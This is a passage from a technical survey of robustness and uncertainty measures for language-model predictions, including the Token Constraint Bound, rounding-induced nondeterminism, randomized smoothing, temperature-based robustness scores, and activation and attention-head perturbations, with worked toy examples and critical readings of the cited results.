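| Remark, instruction to use algebra, no worked examples | 0% | 1.00 | 11.29 | 49,450 |

The last row is the paper's most striking example of a wrong answer that is hard to change. The wrong answer's TCB is about 6,000 times that of the correct answer, but its margin is only 3.5 times as large. If a single rival token held nearly all the remaining probability, the TCB formula implies that the rival's embedding was about 1.1 units from the top token's, which gives a flip distance of about 10. Changing the wrong answer would therefore take a large move in the hidden state, but not one thousands of times larger than changing the correct answer would.

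TCB also adds little to the simpler measures on this problem. The eight prompts form 28 pairs. The prompt with the larger margin has the higher TCB in 25 of them, and the prompt with the smaller effective vocabulary size has the higher TCB in 26, with one exception and one tie. Eight prompts for one question are too few to be conclusive, but the geometry of the embeddings doesn't seem to change the ranking much here.

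Another experiment tested the role of that geometry. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues took the ten strongest competing tokens and recalculated TCB with their embeddings moved halfway towards the top token's, and again with them moved away from it by half the original distance. They kept the hidden state and the probabilities fixed. For 90% of prompts, TCB was highest with the embeddings close together and lowest with them spread out. This held for 95% of prompts with an effective vocabulary size below 20 and 80% of those with one above 100, presumably because ten tokens matter less when many others are competing.

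This confirms that the formula's result depends on the embeddings, but it doesn't show that real predictions become more robust. In a working model, moving an embedding also changes its token's logit. If Sydney's embedding in the toy model moves halfway to Canberra's, from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), its logit rises from 3 to 3.5. The margin and the distance between the embeddings both halve, so the hidden state must still move 0.71 for Sydney to tie with Canberra. The experiment left out this change in the margin because it kept the old probabilities, which the altered embeddings would not have produced.

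### Choosing prompts by TCB

The most practical result is about choosing prompts. Liu and colleagues compared a baseline prompt with prompts chosen for low perplexity on the correct answer and prompts chosen for both accuracy and high TCB. They then changed the inputs by paraphrasing questions, replacing words with synonyms, reordering or swapping the worked examples, and adding a distracting sentence. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy under these changes.

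| Prompts | Average accuracy | Average TCB | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.55 | 15.4 | 0.25 |
| Chosen by perplexity | 0.70 | 18.2 | 0.40 |
| Chosen by accuracy and TCB | 0.72 | 35.8 | 0.65 |

The last two groups have almost the same average accuracy, so better prompts overall can't by themselves explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.40. If the gap holds up, a measure of the final hidden state helps predict how well a prompt withstands changes in wording. But the comparison has no error margins and leaves out prompts chosen by logit margin or flip distance, either of which might have done at least as well.

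A second table in the paper gives similar improvements for questions the model found easy and those it found ambiguous. On the ambiguous MMLU questions (multiple-choice questions from academic subjects), worst-case accuracy rose from 15% to 30%. Liu and colleagues call this table "illustrative of observed trends", and its numbers can't all be measurements. For a logit margin of m, the effective vocabulary size is at least 1 + 1/cosh(m), where cosh(m) = (exp(m) + exp(−m))/2. This minimum is 1.43 for a margin of 1.5, but the table pairs an average margin of 1.5 with an average effective vocabulary size of 1.01. No mixture of larger and smaller margins can produce both averages. All four rows for ambiguous questions give effective vocabulary sizes below the minimum for their margins.

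The averages in that table are also hard to interpret because a single very large TCB can raise them so much. If 99 predictions have a TCB of 10 and one has a TCB of 49,450, the average is about 504, which isn't close to any of them. Medians would be more informative.

One finding sits awkwardly with the paper's main hypothesis, that effective context produces a higher TCB. Liu and colleagues put 16 different prefixes before the same continuation and measured how far each was in meaning from a target prefix. TCB increased with the distance:

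TCB = 5.012 × distance + 1.249

The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 is a perfect fit), but the prefixes least like the target had the highest TCB. A less relevant prefix may leave the model with a flatter distribution, which would also be consistent with the correlation of 0.95 on diverse prompts. A high TCB is therefore weak evidence of a good prompt unless the prediction is also known to be confident.

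TCB may be more useful for following a single text as the model writes it. In a test where the model was told to repeat "banana" five times, TCB often fell sharply when the second-best token became more probable. It later stayed high while the model was stuck in a loop. But the probability of the second-best token already reveals the dips, so this test doesn't show that TCB is needed to find them.

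### Confident but fragile predictions

Liu and colleagues distinguish TCB from uncertainty scores by claiming that a prediction can be confident yet fragile. They name four ways the measures can conflict: a prediction can be accurate but unstable, inaccurate but stable, confident but unstable, or uncertain but stable. They support the second with measurements from the Felix problem and offer what they call conceptual examples for the others.

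In the paper's example of a confident but unstable prediction, a model answers a question about the main ingredient of concrete with "Cement", with a probability of 0.95, a logit margin of 5 and a TCB of 1.8. Under the formula, this combination is possible only if at least one rival's embedding is almost 11 units from that of "Cement", which is about ten times the distance implied by the last row of the Felix table. The example couldn't occur in Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the paper's tests, unless some distances between its embeddings are far larger than the one implied by that row.

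The calculation with embeddings 1 and 4 units apart shows that a prediction can, in principle, be confident but fragile. Nobody seems to have counted how many such predictions a real model makes, although it would be easy to compute the flip distance for thousands of predictions with a probability of about 0.9 and see how widely it varies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly used one model and a limited set of scenarios.

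### Rounding errors as a natural test

Small disturbances also occur in ordinary use. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order differs between graphics processors (GPUs), and it may also change on the same GPU when it handles more requests at once. These differences spread through the network and change the logits slightly.

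*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs that should have been identical under greedy decoding. Where two runs diverged, rounding had swapped the order of the two most probable tokens. In reasoning models, these tokens often had nearly equal probabilities. The divergence was worst with BF16, a number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits, and almost disappeared with the more precise FP32.

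A single flip can change the rest of the answer, because everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier measurements across 12 hardware and software set-ups, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens. An answer of thousands of tokens can contain many near-ties, so a large flip distance at one token doesn't make the whole answer stable.

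One way to prevent such flips is to remove the disturbance. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions in the network's linear layers, where most of the computation happens, and the outputs of those layers then matched exactly on three types of GPU. They also found that other disturbances are easy to mistake for hardware effects. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the date, so the prompt changed when test runs continued past midnight. Those runs showed a difference in divergence of up to 37.6% that was unrelated to the hardware.

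The other way is to widen the margin. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) trained a model with a penalty that applied whenever the top two logits were too close relative to the rounding noise they had measured. On GSM8K, flips caused by changing the number of simultaneous requests fell by 35%, and divergence fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with greater losses for larger target margins. This may be because the penalty also widens the margin in cases where the model's uncertainty was justified.

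The remaining flips had a median logit gap of 0.125, the same as without the penalty. Training had reduced the number of near-ties between the top two tokens without changing how small the gap must be for rounding to flip the prediction. This is good evidence that the margin predicts flips when the disturbance is small and affects the logits in a roughly constant way.

Rounding errors would also provide a fair test of the geometric measures. Researchers could record the margin, flip distance and TCB at every token, run the same prompts on different hardware and see which measure best identifies the tokens that change. TCB would probably do badly when the distribution is flat. The flip distance might do no better than the margin, because rounding errors arise throughout the network, not only in the last hidden state.

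### Certifying a radius with noise

The flip distance has an exact formula because the step from the last hidden state to the logits is linear. A disturbance to the input passes through many nonlinear layers, so no such formula exists for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to guarantee a safe distance for image classifiers without analysing the layers.

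Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that wins most often. If the top class wins a share p_A of the noisy copies and the next class a share p_B, the smoothed answer can't change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

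The probability that gives a certified distance here is the share of disturbed copies on which the same class wins. Measuring this share tests inputs near the original, whereas a softmax probability comes from one run on one input and contains no information about nearby inputs.

Suppose we add noise with σ = 2 to the hidden state in the two-token example. With embeddings 1 unit apart, the top token still ranks first in 84% of the noisy copies. With embeddings 4 units apart, it ranks first in only 60%, although its softmax probability is 0.88 in both cases. Putting these percentages into the formula gives radii of 2 and 0.5, which equal the flip distances. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that the radius always equals the flip distance for a linear classifier with two classes.

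For other classifiers, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original. The original may misclassify a point very close to the input even when the correct class wins the vote among the noisy copies. The shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty. But the proof assumes nothing about the network, and no method can certify a larger radius from the two shares alone.

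The noise is usually much larger than the disturbance it protects against. For an input of 4,096 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 32, while the certified radius in the example is 0.64. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate, and 49% of its answers were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of answers were both correct and certified to a radius of 3. In these images, a radius of 1 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

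Text is harder to certify than images because a word can't change by a small amount. Replacing one token with another moves the input by the difference between their embeddings. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) calls full certification over tokens intractable and offers a rough analysis of the first layer instead. This analysis gives no guarantee for some replacements, because they move the input further than the certified radius.

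## Raising the sampling temperature until a correct answer fails

Moving the hidden state changes the input to the last step of the calculation. Another test leaves the calculation unchanged and makes the random draw at the end noisier by raising the temperature, a setting in most sampling programs.

### What temperature does

The program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax:

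p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_V / T))

At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature concentrates them on the top token, and a higher one spreads them out. These are the toy model's probabilities at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

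Canberra keeps the highest probability at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the entropy of a single prediction never falls as the temperature rises. They also point out that the new probabilities can be computed from the old ones alone, by raising each p_i to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

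A logit is the hidden state times an output embedding, so dividing the logits by T has the same effect as dividing the hidden state by T. A temperature of 2 is equivalent to moving the toy hidden state from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5). This move has length 1.12, which is more than the flip distance of 0.71, but the top token stays the same. Moving the state straight towards zero never changes the top token, however close the nearest boundary is.

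### The Factual Robustness Score

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, use temperature to measure how firmly a model holds a fact. They start with a question that the model answers correctly at temperature 0, raise the temperature in steps and sample ten answers at each step. The breaking temperature, t_b, is the first temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct.

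Their Factual Robustness Score (FRS) combines the breaking temperature with H, the entropy of the original answer, averaged over its tokens. They compute H from the ten most probable tokens at each position and use logarithms to base 10, so that it runs from 0 to 1. (The paper describes H as the entropy at temperature 0, but it must mean the unscaled probabilities, since at temperature 0 one token has all the probability and the entropy is always zero.) The formula has two steps:

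f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H / (t_b + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

The first term of f increases with the answer's certainty and with the temperature it survives. The second subtracts a penalty for entropy, which is smaller if the answer breaks at a higher temperature. The exponent d, which is at least 1, sets how strongly uncertainty lowers the score. The last step maps f to the range from 0 to 1. With d = 1, an answer with an entropy of 0.2 that breaks at a temperature of 1.2 has f = 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 / 2.2 = 1.67, and an FRS of 2.67 / 3.67 = 0.73.

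The highest temperature tested was 2.0, and any answer that had not broken by then received an FRS of 1, regardless of its entropy. An answer that did break could score at most 0.8, and only if its entropy was zero and it broke at 2.0. The average FRS therefore depends heavily on how many answers did not break at any tested temperature.

### What the experiment found

Fastowski and colleagues tested five models on three sets of factual questions (SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA). For each model and set, they collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0 in no more than five tokens. They then sampled 100 answers per question across ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0.

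| Model | Average FRS, d = 1 | Average FRS, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.761 | 0.587 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.812 | 0.663 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.855 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.923 | 0.875 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.935 | 0.878 |

Larger models scored higher within each family, but the smallest Qwen model outscored a LLaMA model more than twice its size. Qwen-2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini averaged so far above 0.8 that, under the scoring rule, at least two thirds of Qwen-2.5-14B's answers and over 60% of GPT-4o-mini's must never have failed as the temperature rose.

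Accuracy fell with temperature for every model, by more than 60% in some cases for the LLaMA models. Fastowski and colleagues contrast this with Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, who found no significant effect on the accuracy of nine models. Two differences between the tests help reconcile the results. Renze and Guven's finding covers temperatures from 0 to 1.0, half the range of the FRS test, and they didn't restrict their questions to ones the model had already got right. When every answer is correct at the start, accuracy can only fall, but on an ordinary test some wrong answers also become right. Newer models behave much like the ones Renze and Guven tested. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the share of questions answered completely by four recent models changed by less than half a percentage point between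 temperatures 0 and 1.

The correlation between entropy and breaking temperature averaged −0.48 for most of the models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Answers with higher entropy tended to break at lower temperatures, but entropy predicted the breaking temperature poorly. Fastowski and colleagues conclude that the two quantities capture different dimensions of robustness, which is why they combine them.

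Keeping only correct answers given with high confidence may have weakened the correlation, because it left entropy little room to vary. Answers that never broke have no measured breaking temperature, which removes more of the variation. Ten samples also give a noisy estimate of whether accuracy is above or below half. The correlation across all of a model's answers could well be stronger.

### One rival or a thousand

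Even without these problems, entropy and breaking temperature would not match perfectly, because they respond differently to the number of rival tokens. In an example calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published result, two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.8. A single rival has the remaining 0.2 in the first model, while 1,000 rivals share it equally in the second. Every rival's output embedding is 1 unit from the correct token's.

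| | One rival | 1,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each rival | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Logit margin | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Flip distance | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Probability of the correct token at T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breaking temperature | None | 1.2 |

With n equal rivals and a logit margin of m, the correct token's probability is 1 / (1 + n × exp(−m/T)), which drops to one half at

T = m / ln n

For 1,000 rivals this is 8.3 / 6.9, or 1.2. Raising the temperature gives each rival only a little probability, but together they soon have more than the correct token. With one rival, ln n is zero and the correct token's probability never falls to one half, because the more likely of two tokens always has more than half.

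The two measures therefore rank the predictions in opposite order. The answer with one rival has the higher breaking temperature, but the hidden state needs to move only 1.4 units to replace it, compared with a flip distance of 8.3 for the other answer. The answer with one rival is the greater concern under greedy decoding, and the other is the greater concern when sampling at a temperature of 1.5.

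The entropy in the FRS formula makes the problem worse. Over the whole vocabulary, the answer with 1,000 rivals has much higher entropy than the other answer, 0.82 against 0.22 in base-10 units. But the FRS calculates entropy from only the ten most probable tokens, leaving out 991 of the rivals and reducing that answer's entropy to 0.08 at most. As a result, the answer that breaks appears to be the more certain one. Breaking temperature depends on unlikely tokens that this entropy leaves out, which may be another reason for the weak correlation.

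Many sampling programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. If the program keeps only the top ten, the correct token competes with nine others, and its breaking temperature rises from 1.2 to 8.3 / ln 9, or 3.8. The answer would then pass the whole test, although the model's weights and hidden state have not changed. Real models show a similar effect. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy and the others lost at most 10. In those six, every method of discarding unlikely tokens improved accuracy at 1.3. So the sampling procedure causes at least part of the failure at high temperatures, and the fact may be as well encoded as ever.

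### Is this robustness?

Fastowski and colleagues argue that temperature 0 makes a model artificially certain. They say that a robust fact would stay correct over a range of temperatures, and that a fact the model gets right only at temperature 0 isn't stably embedded in its knowledge. They add that most robustness tests alter the prompt and so miss weaknesses that arise while the model generates its answer. They also suggest that developers could find the facts with a low FRS and train the model further on those.

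The argument has some force for anyone who samples, because people do run models at different temperatures. The breaking temperature is the highest they can use before the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

For a one-token answer, though, the breaking temperature seems to be just another summary of the output distribution. Temperature acts after the model has finished computing, so it changes neither the internal states nor the greedy choice. Anyone with the full list of probabilities can calculate the breaking temperature without sampling. For the toy model, the equation exp(−1/T) + exp(−3/T) = 1 gives a breaking temperature of 2.6, so "Canberra" would get the maximum FRS with a probability of only 0.705. A weak correlation with entropy doesn't count against this, because two summaries of the same list can easily diverge, as the logit margin and entropy do in the example with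 1,000 rivals. *SPUQ* (2024) also varies the temperature, along with the prompt, and compares the answers, but it calls the result a measure of uncertainty.

Results on short answers show the same pattern. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, gave 18 open models multiple-choice questions about facts from Wikidata, which most of the models answered with a single token. They reran a tenth of the questions under 37 other sampling set-ups, varying the random seed, the temperature and the rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Accuracy moved by up to 15.7 points in the most sensitive model and by less than half a point in the least sensitive. They also report each model's average probability for the chosen answer and its largest average shift in accuracy across 14 subject areas. The rank correlation between these two figures, calculated from their data, is −0.89, so the models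 whose accuracy shifted least were mostly those with the highest probabilities.

The models that were steadiest under sampling weren't the most knowledgeable. SOLAR-10.7B, the steadiest, gave its answers an average probability of 92% but was right 26% of the time. Steadiness under sampling also didn't carry over to other disturbances. Qwen2.5-14B shifted by at most 1.6 points under any sampling set-up, but lost 26.5 points when Chetvergov and colleagues replaced the standard instruction with a more concise one.

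### Answers of several tokens

Calling the breaking temperature a measure of robustness is easier to justify for longer answers, because an unusual token also changes the hidden states that follow. If the model starts with "The" instead of "Canberra", it may still write "The capital is Canberra", which the FRS test would count as correct. The probabilities along the original answer don't show whether the model can recover this way, so the breaking temperature measures something extra here. The disturbance is still limited to tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability.

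Longer answers also tend to break at lower temperatures. Suppose an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 and a single rival that would make the answer wrong. No token's probability would fall below half at any temperature, but the whole answer has a probability of 0.51 at T = 1 and falls below half at about T = 1.03. This may explain why Fastowski and colleagues found that numerical facts were the most robust and people's names the least. They suggest that a number takes fewer tokens than a name and so offers fewer chances of error. If so, a low FRS for a name is weak evidence that the model encodes it less firmly.

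Temperature 0 isn't a neutral starting point for longer answers either. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, with 0.1 left for irrelevant replies. Two of the three begin with "tap", so that token has a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, "close door" drops to about 0.20 while the other two rise to 0.39, and at temperature 0 its probability is 0. This happens because the program scales one token at a time, which favours answers that share a beginning. If it scaled the probabilities of whole answers, the three would stay equal. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature over part of its range lowers the entropy of the whole text, though they leave open whether this happens in real language models.

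Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used signal detection theory to test how temperature affects full answers. The theory comes from the psychology of perception and separates how well an observer can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes (the criterion). Paying people more for correct detections shifts their criterion but does not change their sensitivity. Cacioli tested whether temperature has the same effect on a language model, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence that the answer is correct. He ran three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials.

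The criterion shifted, but sensitivity rose too. As the temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0, AUROC rose by 7 to 15 points for every model and question set. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 75% to 86% while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. (A human check found that the automatic grader had missed many correct answers, so the true accuracy was probably higher.) The weights didn't change, so the model had not lost knowledge or become better at detecting its own errors. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of log-probabilities, which separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. He also stresses that temperature changes the answers themselves. Sampling at a high temperature produces many errors to which the model assigns low probability, and those are easy to detect.

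*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) also found that the AUROC of average-likelihood scores rose with temperature on maths problems, but in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) higher temperatures didn't consistently improve the detection of false answers. AUROCs measured at different temperatures are calculated from different sets of answers, so a higher AUROC doesn't mean that the score has become better at judging any particular answer.

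## Disturbing the network's internal computation

Changing the model itself is a more direct test of what an answer depends on than raising the temperature, which leaves the network's computation unchanged. Researchers have done this by altering the probabilities a classifier has learned, shifting a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute), and switching off some of its components.

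### How wrong a classifier's probabilities can be

In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ask how far a classifier's learned probabilities could be from the truth before its prediction for one case, such as a patient's diagnosis, would change.

They study generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(c, f) for each class c occurring together with each combination of features f. The prediction is the class with the highest joint probability. To disturb the classifier, they mix its distribution with any other distribution p*:

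p′ = (1 − ε) p + ε p*

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of p* removes the top class's lead. The most damaging p* puts all its probability on the runner-up class with the same features. This leaves the top class with (1 − ε) times its old probability and gives the runner-up (1 − ε) times its old probability plus ε. The two are equal when

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the joint probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up. Suppose a classifier has to choose between flu and a cold:

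| | Common symptoms | Rare symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability with flu | 0.06 | 0.0009 |
| Joint probability with a cold | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of flu given the symptoms | 60% | 90% |
| Robustness, ε | 0.0196 | 0.0008 |

The classifier is more certain about the patient with rare symptoms, but that prediction is about 25 times less robust. If an extra 0.08% of real patients had colds with those symptoms, a cold would be as likely as flu.

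This global measure gives very low values when there are many features, because any exact combination of them is rare. Detavernier and De Bock therefore add a local measure for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. The local measure separately disturbs the probability of each class and of each feature within a class. Suppose flu and colds are equally common, and each of ten observed symptoms has a probability of 0.5 with flu and 0.4 with a cold. The probability of flu is then 90%, the global robustness is 0.0004 and the local robustness is 0.08.

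They distinguish measuring robustness from estimating uncertainty. An uncertainty score estimates how much uncertainty there is, while a robustness measure, ε, gives the amount there could be before the prediction changes. If a hospital uses a classifier trained on another hospital's patients, estimating the uncertainty requires knowing how much the patients differ, which can't be learned from the training data. Computing ε doesn't require this, but anyone deciding whether to trust the prediction still has to judge whether the real difference is larger than ε.

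On artificial data, the uncertainty scores became worse at ranking errors as the training set shrank from 100 examples to 25 and as the training data became less like the test data, while the robustness measures worsened less. The results on real data were less clear. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), Detavernier and De Bock found that entropy ranked errors better than local robustness on 8 of 14 datasets and worse on 6.

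Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both robustness measures with six uncertainty scores. They removed the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. The table counts the datasets on which each kind of measure performed best. Generative forests are more complex classifiers built from decision trees.

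| Setting | Local robustness | Global robustness | One of six uncertainty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Generative forests | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 training examples, 20% of feature values corrupted | 9 | 1 | 4 |

Local robustness came first more often than any single uncertainty score, which matters because a user has to choose a score in advance. As a group, however, the uncertainty scores did about as well as local robustness until the training data became scarce and corrupted.

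Combining the two kinds of measure gives the best evidence that they contain different information. For naive Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock averaged each prediction's rank under global robustness with its rank under an entropy score, using weights fitted to the training data. The combination did better than either measure alone on 8 of 14 datasets, even though global robustness was never the best measure on its own. For generative forests, the same kind of combination did better than both measures on only one dataset.

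### Pushing the concept a model is about to express

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) disturb a language model's hidden states just before it answers. Their causal robustness margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the answer's meaning. They measure it by running the disturbed model and reading its answers, whereas the Token Constraint Bound is calculated from a formula.

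The direction of the push comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that describes how a small change to the hidden state alters the final hidden states, on average over thousands of prompts. Multiplying a layer's hidden state by this matrix, and then by the output embeddings, gives the tokens the model is about to produce.

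Komanduri and colleagues apply the lens to the last token of the prompt in each of the last ten layers. The token that comes first in the most layers is the consensus token. They then push the hidden state in all ten layers at once along that token's direction, so that later layers can't simply restore what an earlier push removed:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × (v / ‖v‖)

Here v is the consensus token's direction in that layer, and α sets the length of the push as a fraction of the hidden state's length. A negative α pushes away from the concept and a positive one towards it. The size of α increases from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, in both directions, until the answer first changes.

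The toy model's only hidden state, (2, 1), has a length of 2.24. If the consensus token is "Canberra", its direction is (1, 0). A push with α = −0.44 moves the state to about (1.02, 1), where Canberra still leads, and one with α = −0.45 moves it to about (0.99, 1), where Sydney leads. The margin is 0.45, which corresponds to a move of 1.01. The flip distance is shorter, at 0.71, because the shortest route to Sydney runs in a different direction. Similarly, a large causal robustness margin shows that pushes along one concept don't easily change an answer, but a push of the same size in another direction still could.

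The experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on five sets of questions. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The table gives the AUROC (in percent) for detecting errors and the mean margins for Llama's right and wrong answers.

| Dataset | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Llama's margin, right | Llama's margin, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.3 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 0.151 | 0.047 |
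| PopQA | 67.0 | 73.6 | 69.7 | 0.127 | 0.043 |
| SciQ | 69.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 0.112 | 0.045 |
| MedQA | 70.6 | 62.4 | 55.8 | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.9 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 0.182 | 0.137 |

Right answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in all 15 cases. Llama's wrong answers on TruthfulQA were almost as hard to change as its right answers on TriviaQA. Komanduri and colleagues say this fits models' inflated confidence in common misconceptions. The grading may also contribute, because a language model judged whether the meaning of TruthfulQA answers had changed, while the short-answer datasets used text matching.

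Text matching could also exaggerate the gap between right and wrong answers. These datasets usually list alternative wordings only for the correct answer. If the test for a changed answer used the same lists, it could treat a reworded right answer as unchanged but would count a reworded wrong answer as changed. Some wrong answers would then seem fragile when only their wording had changed.

### What the margin adds to cheaper scores

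The margin had a positive rank correlation with self-consistency over ten samples and a negative one with token entropy. When an answer was harder to change, the model tended to repeat it across samples and give it high probability. The correlations were often strongest on TriviaQA and were weak on TruthfulQA. Gemma's answers had high self-consistency and low entropy over a wide range of margins, so neither score could be used to identify the fragile ones.

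To test whether the margin adds information, Komanduri and colleagues trained a simple model to predict errors from an existing score, then trained it again with the margin included. When that score was self-consistency, adding the margin raised AUROC in all 15 cases. Outside TruthfulQA, the largest gain was from 65% to 75%, for Gemma on TriviaQA.

Token entropy is a harder baseline to improve on. Adding the margin to entropy raised AUROC in 11 of the 15 cases and lowered it in the other four, including all three models on MedQA. The average gain was 1.8 points, or 0.9 points without TruthfulQA, where entropy was close to chance. Entropy alone also had a higher AUROC than the margin alone in 11 cases. Entropy takes almost no computation, whereas finding one margin can require up to 100 additional answers. The margin therefore adds some information that entropy lacks, but it is hard to recommend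 as a practical error detector.

Its more interesting use may be in studying which answers a model gives after a push. Komanduri and colleagues took a model's wrong answers and checked what replaced them when the push was just large enough to change them. For Llama on TriviaQA, 25% of the wrong answers became right. The share was only 3% to 6% on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects. It reached 52% for Llama on MedQA, but those questions have four options, so a random switch away from a wrong answer is right a third of the time. They also report that the consensus token was often the correct answer even when the model had given a different one, which resembles the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found with probes.

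### Do learned facts gain margin?

If the margin is related to knowledge, it should increase when a model is taught a fact. Komanduri and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on paraphrased statements from Wikipedia about some of the subjects in PopQA. They measured accuracy and margins before and after fine-tuning, both for these subjects and for control subjects absent from the training data.

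| Model | Accuracy on trained subjects | Change in margin, trained subjects | Change in margin, control subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% to 55.4% | +0.018 | −0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% to 32.8% | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.1% to 43.0% | +0.007 | −0.002 |

The Llama result is the most persuasive. The average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 on the 427 questions whose answers went from wrong to right, and fell slightly on those whose answers stayed wrong. It rose even more, from 0.063 to 0.111, on the 87 questions answered correctly both before and after training. Correctness hadn't changed on those questions, so the increase must reflect something else, perhaps that training had reinforced facts the model already knew.

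Qwen's result is much weaker, because its control subjects gained almost as much margin as the trained ones. Control-subject answers that stayed wrong also became harder to change, with the average rising from 0.029 to 0.043. Most of Qwen's gain therefore seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning, which made its answers harder to change whether or not it had learned the relevant facts.

### Switching off attention heads

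Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has 32 of them in the models discussed here, and researchers can often remove several without much harm. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) use this redundancy to test whether a confident answer depends on only a few heads. They call their method Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI).

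The model first generates an answer with greedy decoding. The program then runs the model over that answer 40 times, each time switching off a random selection of attention heads in a layer about 60% of the way up the network. Each head has a 15% chance of being switched off, so about five are off in each run. Each run therefore uses a slightly different subnetwork, which gives its own probability for every token of the answer.

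Mutual information measures how much the subnetworks disagree:

MI = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose four subnetworks choose between Canberra and Sydney:

| Probabilities for "Canberra" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.725, 0.725, 0.725, 0.725 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

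Both rows have the same average prediction. In the first row, every subnetwork's prediction is equally uncertain, whereas in the second each prediction is nearly certain but one subnetwork gives Sydney the highest probability. The answer in the second row therefore depends on which heads are working.

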